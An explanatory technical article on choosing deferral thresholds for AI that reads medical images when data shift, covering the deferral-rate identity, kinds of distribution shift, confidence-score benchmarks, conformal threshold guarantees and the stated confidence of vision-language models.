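# Setting deferral thresholds for AI that reads medical images when the data change

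## How a threshold becomes a workload

AI systems that read medical images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, give each image a score. A hospital or screening programme chooses a threshold score, then acts on the AI's output for images on one side of it and passes the rest to a human reader. Passing an image on is called deferral (many papers write "referral"), and the share of all images passed on is the deferral rate. The threshold therefore determines how much staff must read and how many of the AI's mistakes reach a person who could correct them.

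Developers usually choose the threshold on a test set, a collection of images with known diagnoses gathered before the system went into use. The clinic that uses the system may have different scanners, see younger or healthier patients, or record diagnoses differently. Any such difference between the test set and the clinic's data is a distribution shift. After a shift, the same threshold can produce a different workload and a different number of missed errors, and the two need not change in proportion or even in the same direction.

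### One image and two kinds of rule

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, describe the basic deferral procedure for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. A model receives one photograph and returns a diagnosis and an estimate of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the diagnosis is accepted without review. Otherwise, a medical expert examines the photograph. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, state the same rule for any classifier, using a confidence score instead of uncertainty. They are concerned with silent failures, which are wrong answers that nothing flags.

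The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. With two possible answers, disease probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 both give a confidence of 0.97, and a disease probability of 0.5 gives the lowest possible confidence. A confidence rule defers images with low scores, so it sends borderline images to the human reader whether the AI's answer was disease or no disease.

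A disease-score rule flags every image whose disease probability is above a cut-off. It sends the most obvious cancers to a human, and sends borderline images only if they are above the cut-off. People often describe both rules as "adjusting the threshold", which hides the fact that they pick out different images.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) applied both a disease cut-off and a confidence cut-off to one retinal model. The model classified 1,878 photographs from a public dataset called DDR, 844 of which showed referable retinopathy, meaning moderate disease or worse. At its ordinary disease cut-off, it missed 129 of the 844. Lowering that cut-off to 0.03 eliminated the misses, but the model then also flagged 979 of the 1,034 photographs without referable disease, so 97% of all photographs came out positive.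 Keeping the ordinary cut-off and deferring the fifth of photographs with the lowest confidence gave people far fewer photographs to read, but the AI still missed 72 of the 129.

A system can also use both. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first defers images on which several networks disagree, then applies two disease cut-offs to the rest.

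### Measures of the AI and of the deferral rule

Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the AI marks as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it marks as healthy. Lowering the disease cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The operating point is the sensitivity and specificity that a cut-off produces on a given population.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. Because only the order of the scores matters, the AUC would stay the same if a software update halved every score, but a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer flag any images.

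A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the images to which it gives a disease probability of 0.8 show disease. A model can rank cases well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury from patient records, not images. The models' ranking of patients stayed stable, but the stated risks drifted away from the real ones.

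Calibration can also improve without any benefit to deferral. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides a model's raw outputs by one constant, which makes all its probabilities more or less extreme without reordering them. On APTOS, a smaller retinal dataset, Mardhani used it to cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.035 to 0.019, but the model still made the same 17 misses and 27 false positives. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, likewise found that temperature scaling did nothing for deferral in a system that traces retinal blood vessels pixel by pixel. As Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, a confidence score only has to rank images to determine which ones to defer. Calibration does matter when the threshold is a probability, because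 a rule such as "defer everything below 90%" produces a different workload after temperature scaling.

Four further measures describe the deferral rule:

- Coverage is the share of images that the AI handles alone, or one minus the deferral rate.
- Selective risk is the error rate among those images.
- Error recall is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the rule passes to a human. (It has nothing to do with recalling a patient for more tests, which breast screening programmes also call recall.)
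- The false alarm share is the share of the AI's correct answers that the rule passes to a human anyway.

### The deferral-rate identity

These quantities fit together in one line of arithmetic. Let e be the AI's error rate over all images, R the error recall and F the false alarm share. Of every N images, the AI gets eN wrong, and the rule defers eRN of those. The AI gets (1 − e)N right, and the rule defers (1 − e)FN of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

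deferral rate = eR + (1 − e)F

and the wrong answers that nobody reviews make up

errors left with the AI = e(1 − R)

of all images. Dividing the errors left by the coverage gives the selective risk.

Suppose the AI errs on 5% of the images in the test set, and the rule defers 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 images, 50 answers are wrong, and the rule defers 45 of them. It also defers 190 of the 950 correct answers. The human readers therefore receive 235 images, a deferral rate of 23.5%, and 5 errors remain among the 765 images that the AI handles alone.

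Now the system moves to a clinic with different data and keeps its threshold. The error rate rises to 10%, error recall falls to 70% and the false alarm share rises to 30%. Out of 1,000 images, the AI gets 100 wrong. The rule defers 70 of these, along with 270 of the 900 correct answers, so the readers receive 340 images, or 34%. The other 30 wrong answers stand without a reader's review.

So the workload has risen by not quite half, while unreviewed errors have risen sixfold, because the AI makes twice as many errors and the rule fails to defer three in ten of them, up from one in ten. Selective risk rises from 0.7% to 4.5%.

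A manager who watched only the size of the queue would have trouble seeing this. When e is small, the deferral rate depends mostly on the term (1 − e)F, which measures how often the rule defers correct answers. At the test-set values, raising the false alarm share by one percentage point adds 9.5 images per thousand to the queue, while lowering error recall by one point removes half an image. The readers would not notice much either, because the AI was wrong on 19% of the images they received before the move and 21% afterwards.

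A confidence score is useful only to the extent that R and F differ. If they are equal, the rule defers wrong and right answers at the same rate, as random deferral would, and the identity gives a selective risk of e.

Human readers misjudge some of the images they receive, so the clinic's total errors exceed those left with the AI. The quantity e combines missed disease with false positives, although a missed cancer and a needless further test do very different harm. The same calculation works for a disease-score rule if diseased and healthy images replace wrong and right answers, but the result then depends on how common the disease is.

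### What to hold fixed

Changing the threshold changes both the deferral rate and the error recall. When the data change, a clinic can therefore generally keep only one of the three as it was on the test set. The table continues the example, and its last two rows assume plausible values for how R and F trade off on the new data.

| | Deferral rate | Error recall | False alarm share | Errors left per 1,000 images |
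|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 23.5% | 90% | 20% | 5 |
| New data, same threshold | 34% | 70% | 30% | 30 |
| New data, same deferral rate | 23.5% | 55% | 20% | 45 |
| New data, same error recall | 63% | 90% | 60% | 10 |

Keeping the threshold requires no action from the clinic, but the clinic then controls neither the workload nor the safety. With all settings frozen, for example, the thyroid system of Sadib and colleagues sent 31.1% of images to a radiologist on its home dataset and 83.7% on another.

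Keeping the deferral rate means moving the threshold until the queue returns to its old length. The clinic can do this using only a batch of recent scores, without diagnoses, so this is the one of the two outcomes it can enforce. It suits a department with a set number of reading hours. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies a fixed rate because sometimes nobody can assign a penalty to a deferral, and the bottleneck is how fast people can work through the deferred cases. In the example, however, protecting the readers from extra work leaves 45 errors unreviewed, the worst outcome in the table.

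Keeping the error recall constant would be the natural choice for safety, but it is the hardest to carry out. To know what share of its errors the AI has deferred, the clinic must know which answers were wrong, including those no human looked at. That requires confirmed diagnoses for a sample of local images, which can take months or years to arrive in cancer screening. Even then, a constant recall of 90% leaves twice as many errors undeferred as before, because the AI now makes twice as many.

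Band and colleagues' protocol ranks all images in an evaluation set by uncertainty and refers a chosen proportion of them. Applying it to a new dataset resets the threshold to maintain that proportion. Published curves of accuracy against deferral rate can therefore mislead readers about workload, because they don't show how it would change in a clinic that kept its threshold fixed instead of its deferral rate.

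The choice between these policies is older than medical AI. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and may reject unclear ones. Chow considered both minimising the expected cost of the system's decisions and minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate. In 1970 Chow described how errors fall as rejections rise. El-Yaniv and Wiener named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks, plotting selective risk against coverage.

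Geifman and El-Yaniv also proposed setting the threshold to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered images. Their algorithm searches a labelled sample for a threshold that keeps this rate below a target, with a chosen probability of 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs, a target of 1% led to a system that answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The proof requires later images to come from the same distribution as the labelled sample, and images from a new clinic may not.

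The right threshold can depend on the data even when the system has perfect knowledge. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that three goals lead to the same kind of rule: minimising total loss when each deferral carries a fixed penalty, deferring as little as possible under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. For each goal, the best system calculates the expected loss from answering each image and defers the image if that loss is above a cut-off. With a fixed penalty, the cut-off equals the penalty. With a target risk or coverage, the cut-off depends on the distribution of the data, so somebody has to recompute it when the distribution changes.

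### Five kinds of shift

What a clinic should recompute depends on what has changed. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) classify these changes by which step between patient and label differs, and most of the terms below follow theirs.

Acquisition shift is a change in how the body is imaged. For example, a model might be developed on brain scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines, whose images would differ even if the anatomy were identical.

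In population shift, the patients differ from those in the training data, for instance in age, sex or ethnicity. *The silent trial* reports on a model for detecting obstructed kidneys that a hospital ran without acting on its output. The patients were on average 35 weeks old, compared with 61 weeks in the training data, and performance dropped steeply. The age difference may have contributed, but so may the different mix of left and right kidneys and a change in image processing. Giving the model age and side as extra inputs improved the AUC only slightly, so much of the drop probably came from something else. Real shifts tend to involve several changes at once.

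Severity shift is a change in how advanced the disease is among people who have it. It is close to what Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift, a change in how a disease appears in the anatomy. Band and colleagues tested it by training retinal models on eyes with no, mild or moderate retinopathy, then showing them 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease. Advanced disease has stronger signs, which should make it easier to recognise, but it also has signs that were absent from the training images, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye.

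Prevalence shift is a change in the share of patients who have the disease. Developers often create it deliberately, because a model learns little from a training set with very few cancers. The breast cancer model in Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, was trained on a collection in which 22.7% of images were positive, compared with around 2% in the screening populations on which they evaluated it. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that decision rules tuned at one prevalence may not hold at another, and that accuracy, still among the field's most common measures, also changes with prevalence.

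Finally, labelling shift is a change in what the label means. Two centres in an international project may grade the same image differently because their grading scales differ slightly, or because senior radiologists assign the labels at one and trainees at the other. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than reconciling the labels or redoing some of them. Labelling shift also affects the measurement of e, R and F, since all three depend on which answers count as wrong.

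Even within one hospital, a test set can differ from the clinic's cases because of how people collected it. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only when it looks suspicious, so a test set with biopsy-confirmed labels leaves out most of the harmless moles that doctors see at a skin clinic.

### Whether the order survives

A shift's effect on the scores matters more for choosing a threshold than its cause. Some shifts raise or lower the scores but keep their order, so diseased images still tend to score above healthy ones. The AUC stays the same, but a different threshold would now work better than the old one. Other shifts mix up the order. No threshold can then bring back the old performance, and the clinic can restore error recall only by deferring many more correct answers.

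Roschewitz and colleagues show the milder case. They set their breast cancer model's threshold on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity equals specificity, and then ran the model on images from other manufacturers. The AUC held up, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. On the worst-affected scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless) was 0.30. The team then replaced each score with the score at the same percentile on the original scanner, which raised the index to 0.65. This replacement cannot change the order of the images, so the original scores already contained the information needed for the improvement.

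A change of scanner sometimes reduces performance more than this. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), a model reading CT scans of the kidney had an AUC of 0.819 on scanners from the manufacturer it was trained on and 0.763 on others, although the results varied by about as much as that difference. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial drops in AUC on real mammograms from unfamiliar scanners, larger for some machines than for others. A clinic cannot tell whether its model will do much worse just from knowing that the scanner is new, but it can find out by testing the model on labelled local images.

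A confidence rule can also fail when a shift preserves the order of the disease scores but disrupts the order of the confidence scores, which should rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose two healthy images have disease scores of 0.4 and 0.1, the disease cut-off is 0.5, and the rule defers any answer with confidence below 0.7. The AI's confidence on the first image is 0.6, so the rule defers it to a human, and the AI correctly clears the second. If a new scanner then adds 0.4 to every disease score, the images score 0.8 and 0.5, still in the same order. The AI now calls the first image diseased with enough confidence to avoid review, which is a silent failure, and the rule defers the second. The AUC would not reveal any of this, because adding a constant to every score does not change it.

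When both orders break down, deferral is close to random. Mardhani trained a model on APTOS and ran it unchanged on DDR, deferring the most uncertain 20% of photographs each time. The AUC fell from 0.97 on APTOS to 0.58 on DDR. On APTOS, the model made 33 errors in 366 photographs. The rule caught 19 of them (58%) and deferred 16% of the photographs the model had read correctly. On DDR, the model made 753 errors in 1,878 photographs. The rule caught 175 of them (23%) and deferred 18% of the correctly read photographs. Readers received the same share of photographs both times, but the errors left with the AI rose from 38 to 308 per thousand photographs. The APTOS sample is small, but a few photographs could not account for a change this large.

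But the order of the confidence scores can also persist when accuracy falls. When Maganti tested the vessel-tracing system on two other retinal datasets, its overlap with expert tracings fell by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. The probability that a wrongly labelled pixel ranked as more uncertain than a correctly labelled one stayed above 0.83, compared with 0.88 on the original dataset. Many tracing errors lie along the edges of vessels, which are ambiguous in images from any camera, so this result may not apply to whole-image diagnoses.

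Prevalence shift falls between the two cases. If diseased images become more common but look the same as before, the AUC does not change. Error recall can still change, because it averages over two types of error. Suppose the rule catches 90% of false positives but only 60% of missed cancers. As cancer becomes more common, missed cancers make up a larger share of the errors, and overall recall falls towards 60% even though the AI treats each image as it did before.

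Telling a prevalence shift from an acquisition shift is therefore worth some effort, but the AI's outputs alone are a poor guide. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note that a new scanner and a rise in disease can change the distribution of scores in similar ways. In their mammography experiments with 250 exams, a test that compared score distributions detected only 25% of acquisition shifts, while nearly all the tests that compared image features detected at least 80%. The two shifts also need different corrections. Percentile matching, which restored the breast cancer model's performance on its new scanner, assumes that disease is about as common as before. If scores have risen because more patients have cancer, matching them to the old distribution pushes some of those cancers back below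 the threshold.

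## Benchmarks that ask how many errors a confidence score catches

Error recall and the false alarm share depend on the confidence score as well as the threshold. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the simplest score, the probability a network assigns to its own answer. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) tested whether any of them is better at identifying wrong answers on medical images.

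### Nine scores on six datasets

Three of the datasets contain images only 28 pixels square: CT slices of abdominal organs, patches of colon tissue, and microscope images of kidney cells. The other three contain larger images: chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and retinal photographs. For each dataset, the team trained a standard image classifier five times, from different random starting points, and scored its answers on test images.

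Image classifiers usually end in a step called softmax, which turns raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The baseline score was the softmax probability of the predicted class. Most of the eight other scores need extra computation. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the same image through the network ten times, switching off a random tenth of its units each time, and averages the results. The ensemble averages the probabilities from three separately trained networks. TrustScore measures distances between images in the network's internal representation. It divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. ConfidNet is a second network trained to predict the probability the first one gives to the true class.

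Bernhardt and colleagues compared the scores by the share of errors each one missed (one minus the error recall), with the false alarm share held at 20%. They avoided selective risk because it falls whenever the classifier becomes more accurate, even if the confidence score is no better. For example, the ensembles raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but their confidence scores were not consistently better at finding the remaining errors.

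No other confidence score consistently beat plain softmax across the six datasets. Repeating most of the tests with two other network designs gave the same result. TrustScore did well on some datasets but fell far behind on the kidney cells and the pneumonia X-rays. With softmax, a right answer had more than a 75% chance of getting a higher score than a wrong one on every dataset, but the team still described the share of missed errors as very high on most of them.

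A fixed false alarm share does not fix the workload. With F at 0.2, the deferral-rate identity becomes

deferral rate = 0.2 + e(R − 0.2)

so the queue also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The softmax classifier erred on 9.8% of the organ slices and 33.7% of the kidney cells. The table shows the deferral rates for a score that does no better than chance (R = 20%), for one that catches 60% of errors, and for a perfect one.

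| | Error rate | Deferral rate if R = 20% | If R = 60% | If R = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ slices | 9.8% | 20.0% | 23.9% | 27.8% |
| Kidney cells | 33.7% | 20.0% | 33.5% | 47.0% |

At this false alarm share, a score that catches more errors also defers more cases, because the extra deferrals are all wrong answers. With an error recall of 60%, the AI would fail to defer 39 wrong answers per thousand organ slices and 135 per thousand kidney cells.

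A more recent paper, *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026), disputes the finding that softmax is hard to beat. They trained a small network to recognise an ensemble's mistakes on a validation set, which is a set of labelled images kept out of the ensemble's training. They measured the average selective risk, which is calculated by ranking the images by confidence, removing the least confident one at a time, and averaging the error rates among those that remain. Across twelve medical datasets, their method cut this average by 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble.

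That would be a large gain, but there are reasons for caution. The small network receives only two inputs, the ensemble's top probability and the entropy (spread) of its averaged probabilities. With two possible answers, the top probability determines the entropy, so the second input adds no information. Some test sets also seem tiny. The rates for one collection of head CT scans fit a test set of about 30 images, on which the new method deferred two images, the ordinary ensemble deferred five, and each left two errors.

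### Confidence scores under shift

Bernhardt and colleagues mostly tested on images from the same source as the training data. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) also tested on shifted data. They blurred, brightened and distorted test images, and they held out from training whole hospitals or laboratory batches (an acquisition shift) and particular kinds of lesion (a manifestation shift). The table gives the average selective risk of plain softmax confidence, in per cent.

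| | No shift | Damaged images | New hospital or batch | Unfamiliar lesion type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

In the skin results, a good score on familiar data did not carry over to every kind of new data. The system handled images from new hospitals adequately, but on kinds of lesion missing from its training data, about half of the answers it kept were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Some of these unfamiliar lesions were benign but had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant ones in the training data.

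None of the other scores prevented silent failures reliably. Monte Carlo dropout helped a little in most settings, lowering the figure for chest X-rays from new hospitals from 23.1 to 22.1. The rankings were also unstable. One method, in which the network learns to output its own confidence, beat all the others on skin images from one hospital and fell behind on images from another. A hospital therefore cannot safely pick a confidence score from its average position in a benchmark. (Some apparent failures may not be failures at all: Bungert and colleagues thought that one very confident error in the skin data might be a wrong label.)

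### Thresholds fixed before the test

A hospital must commit to a threshold in advance, but neither benchmark required this. Sadib and colleagues did set their thresholds in advance in their thyroid study. They divided 5,000 ultrasound images into five groups of 1,000 and used each group once as the test set. In each round, they used 3,000 of the other images for training, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 for calibration and 400 only for setting thresholds.

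The main policy had three thresholds. The first limited disagreement between the five networks and let through 80% of the images used to set the thresholds. The other two were probability cut-offs. For images that passed the first threshold, the system suggested no biopsy below the lower cut-off, recommended a biopsy above the upper one, and deferred everything in between. The team set the lower cut-off at the highest value at which at least 98% of the no-biopsy suggestions were correct, and the upper one at the lowest value at which at least 95% of the biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules.

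On the test images, the biopsy recommendations met their target, at 95.1%, but the no-biopsy suggestions exceeded their permitted error rate of 2%. The system made 443 of these suggestions over the five rounds, and 14 (3.2%) were for malignant nodules. The deferral rate averaged 31.1% but ranged from 22.9% to 39.3% between rounds, even though all the images came from one dataset.

Much of this is due to small numbers. The system suggested no biopsy for about 9% of images, so a threshold-setting sample of 400 would contain only about 35 such suggestions. One mistake among 35 is an error rate of 2.9%, so a single malignant nodule could determine the cut-off. The lower cut-off was a probability of 0.010 in one round and 0.378 in another.

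The team then froze a version trained on the first dataset and ran it on 614 images from a second one. The same policy deferred 63.0% of these images, about twice the 31.1% it deferred on the first dataset. (The 83.7% deferral rate on the second dataset came from a stricter policy, which had let only half of the threshold-setting images past the disagreement check.) Even with more images deferred, only 62.4% of the remaining biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. Malignant nodules were less common in the second dataset, at 38% of images compared with 71%, but that alone would have lowered the figure only to about 83%. The rest of the drop occurred because the model separated malignant from benign nodules less well, with an AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.94.

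Plain softmax confidence did well again in the study by Sadib and colleagues, ranking errors better than their main measure of uncertainty, disagreement between networks. Its average selective risk was 3.1%, compared with 4.5% for disagreement.

### What a validation set can show about error recall

A hospital can choose a threshold for a target error recall by running the AI on images with confirmed diagnoses and sorting the wrong answers from least to most confident. If there are 50 errors and the target is 90%, the threshold is the confidence of the 45th error. Deferring every answer at or below that confidence catches 45 of the 50. The false alarm share is the share of correct answers that are also deferred, and the deferral-rate identity then gives the expected workload.

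Fifty errors are too few to measure error recall precisely. If a threshold catches 45 of 50 errors in a fresh sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true error recall runs from about 78% to 97%, so the threshold could miss anywhere from 3% to 22% of errors. A threshold chosen on those same 50 errors does slightly worse than it appears to, because the hospital placed it exactly where the 45th error fell. On average it will catch 45/51 of future errors, or 88%, rather than 90%.

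The width of the interval depends on the number of errors, not the number of images. If the AI is wrong on 5% of images, the hospital needs 1,000 confirmed diagnoses to collect 50 errors. To narrow the interval to about three percentage points on either side, it would need roughly 380 errors, which would take 7,700 images. Even published benchmarks can have fewer errors than that. In the breast ultrasound test set of Bernhardt and colleagues, the classifier got about 40 of roughly 156 images wrong.

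The false alarm share is much easier to measure. The same 1,000 images contain 950 correct answers, enough to estimate a false alarm share of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. A hospital can therefore predict its workload fairly well from a validation set that provides little information about how many errors the rule will miss.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods, one of two kinds that allow for sampling error when setting the threshold, use the ranks of past cases to give a guarantee about the next one. If the next error at the clinic comes from the same source as the 50 validation errors, it is equally likely to fall into any of the 51 places in the ranking by confidence. Setting the threshold at the 46th-lowest confidence among the validation errors therefore gives a probability of at least 46/51, just over 90%, that the next error falls at or below it and is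 deferred. This holds for any model and any confidence score, but with a poor score, many correct answers are deferred as well.

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the validation sets the hospital might have collected, so the threshold from its actual set may fall short. A confidence-bound method limits the chance of this. To be 95% sure of an error recall of at least 90%, the hospital must set the threshold at the 49th of its 50 validation errors, counting from the least confident. That threshold falls short only if at least 49 of the 50 errors came from the least confident 90% of all errors, which has a probability of 3.4%. With 28 or fewer validation errors, the hospital can meet the standard only by deferring every case.

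The same reasoning can limit selective risk, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, did this for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. They used a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers, such as 20%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 5%.
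2. List candidate thresholds, in this case 100.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them. From these counts, calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate that remains plausible.
4. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of candidates. With 100 chances of a lucky result, each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.05%.
5. Among the candidates whose bound is 20% or less, keep the one that accepts the most answers. If there are none, accept no answers.

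Allowing for luck takes many cases when the error limit is strict. To certify an error rate of at most 5% at one threshold chosen in advance, a hospital needs 59 accepted answers with no mistakes. If it chooses among 100 candidate thresholds, it needs 149.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the procedure on five models with downloadable weights and three collections of questions about medical images. They compared it with the obvious alternative, which accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate on the calibration questions within 20%. The error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 14 of 36 cases with the alternative and in 1 of 20 with certified thresholds, about what a 5% chance of failure allows. On a collection of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, the certified thresholds for the best confidence scores accepted 48% to 55% of answers from the three most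 accurate models. With a 5% error limit, the procedure certified no threshold for any model.

Labels can also help improve the confidence score. With 1,000 labelled questions from that collection, the team used half to retrain a confidence estimator and half to set its threshold. The share of answers accepted under a single guarantee for all five models rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. But with 500 labels and one model whose original score was already good, retraining left too few labels to set the threshold, and the share accepted under a guarantee was 5.1%, compared with 48.7% without retraining.

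All these guarantees assume that the cases are exchangeable, which means that the validation cases and future cases could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Images of the same patient break this assumption even without a shift, because a model's errors on them tend to occur together. Khanmohammadi and colleagues show the effect of ignoring such dependence in a test where five models answered each question. For one score, counting every answer as a separate observation appeared to certify 26.9% of answers, while counting each question once certified 6.0%. The larger set had an error rate of 20.9%, above the promised limit. A hospital should therefore usually treat each patient, rather than each image, as one observation.

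Distribution shift violates the assumption more severely. If a new scanner makes the AI confidently wrong, the next error is no longer equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, and tends to fall near the top, above the threshold. If half of the errors at the new clinic have higher confidence than every validation error, error recall cannot exceed 50%, whatever level was certified. Collecting more labels at the original site doesn't help, because they only make the estimate for that site more precise. The new clinic needs its own labelled cases to restore the guarantee.

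### Confidence that a model states in words

Users of a vision-language model often cannot see its internal probabilities, but they can prompt it to state its confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a threshold on that stated confidence could decide which brain MRI images to pass to a clinician. For each MRI slice, eight open-weight models with 3 to 27 billion parameters output whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, along with a confidence from 0 to 100. The test included 1,206 slices from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers.

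For each model, the team searched every threshold for the one that accepted the most slices within a given error budget. On the glioma patients, no threshold for any model met a budget of 5%. At 10%, the best threshold accepted 24.4% of slices for Gemma-4-12B and at most 2.5% for the other models. At 20%, it accepted 48.3% for Gemma-4-12B, 57.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, and none for the medical model MedGemma-4B. Because the search used the correct answers, a hospital choosing its threshold beforehand would probably do worse.

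The models reuse a few round numbers as confidence scores. Most of them gave the same score, such as 90, to hundreds of slices. With any threshold, the clinic must accept or defer all of those slices together, so it cannot adjust its workload smoothly.

The models were also poor at the task. None reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.70 on the patients. The labels came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of scan, but the model saw only a single slice, which may not always have shown the abnormality. To check whether such doubtful cases explained the result, the team tested four of the models on slices with large lesions and on negative slices far from any lesion. Still, no threshold met the 5% budget.

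Stated confidence also related differently to accuracy in patients and volunteers. Gemma-4-12B was more confident when it reported a tumour than when it reported none, so higher confidence tended to accompany correct answers for patients but errors for volunteers. For each of the two answers, its average confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong. The average confidences in the table cover both groups together, and the 44% is calculated from the model's published sensitivity and specificity.

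| Gemma-4-12B's answer | Average stated confidence | Right among patients | Right among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| No tumour | 90.5% | 44% | 100% |

In both patients and volunteers, the model was more confident when it answered "tumour" than when it answered "no tumour". Among the patients, 70% of slices showed a lesion or treatment-related change, so "tumour" was more likely to be right, and high confidence went with correct answers. Every slice from a volunteer counted as healthy, so every "tumour" answer was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82.

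Sabbaghziarani and colleagues express this as an equation. Let q be the share of "tumour" answers, c₁ and c₀ the average confidence in "tumour" and "no tumour" answers, and p₁ and p₀ the shares of those answers that are right. The covariance between confidence and correctness, which has the same sign as the correlation, is

q(1 − q)(c₁ − c₀)(p₁ − p₀) + W

where W measures whether, among answers of the same kind, the right ones get higher confidence. For Gemma-4-12B, c₁ − c₀ is about 0.065. Among patients p₁ − p₀ is about 0.38, which makes the first term positive. Among volunteers it is −1, which makes the first term negative, and W is zero because all answers of the same kind are equally right or wrong. In a model that is surer of "no tumour", such as InternVL2.5-8B, the signs are the other way round. The correlation switched sign between the two groups for all eight models, although for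 some it was close to zero among the patients.

Only W shows whether a model's confidence carries any information about its own mistakes, and a threshold can appear to work even when it carries none. For Gemma-4-12B, a threshold between the two averages would mostly accept the "tumour" answers. At the 20% error budget, accepting all of them regardless of confidence kept 51.9% of the patients' slices, more than the best confidence threshold did. If only 10% of slices had shown a lesion, and the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, 81% of those "tumour" answers would have been wrong instead of 17%. Confidence did sometimes help. Gemma-4-12B kept a quarter of slices at a 10% error rate, which it could not have done by accepting every "tumour" answer, since 17% of those were wrong.

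Testing only on healthy volunteers would have made InternVL2.5-8B look safe without deferral. It met the 5% budget on them without deferring any slices because it rarely reported a tumour. Among the patients, it missed 58% of the slices with a lesion.

### Where confidence does help

These models were fairly small, but size alone may not solve the problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) found that overconfidence persisted in models with 2 to 38 billion parameters and under several ways of asking for confidence. In *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), an earlier audit by members of the brain MRI team, the most accurate of six models also had the highest average confidence on its wrong answers, at 97%.

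The available tests cover cheaper or older commercial models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave 78 cases to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's top diagnosis matched the consensus of two dermatologists in 29.1% of comparisons, about as often as a third dermatologist's did (28.6%). The models' stated confidence, on a scale of one to five, was almost unrelated to the difficulty of the case. The quality of stated confidence also varies between commercial models. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy of 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash.

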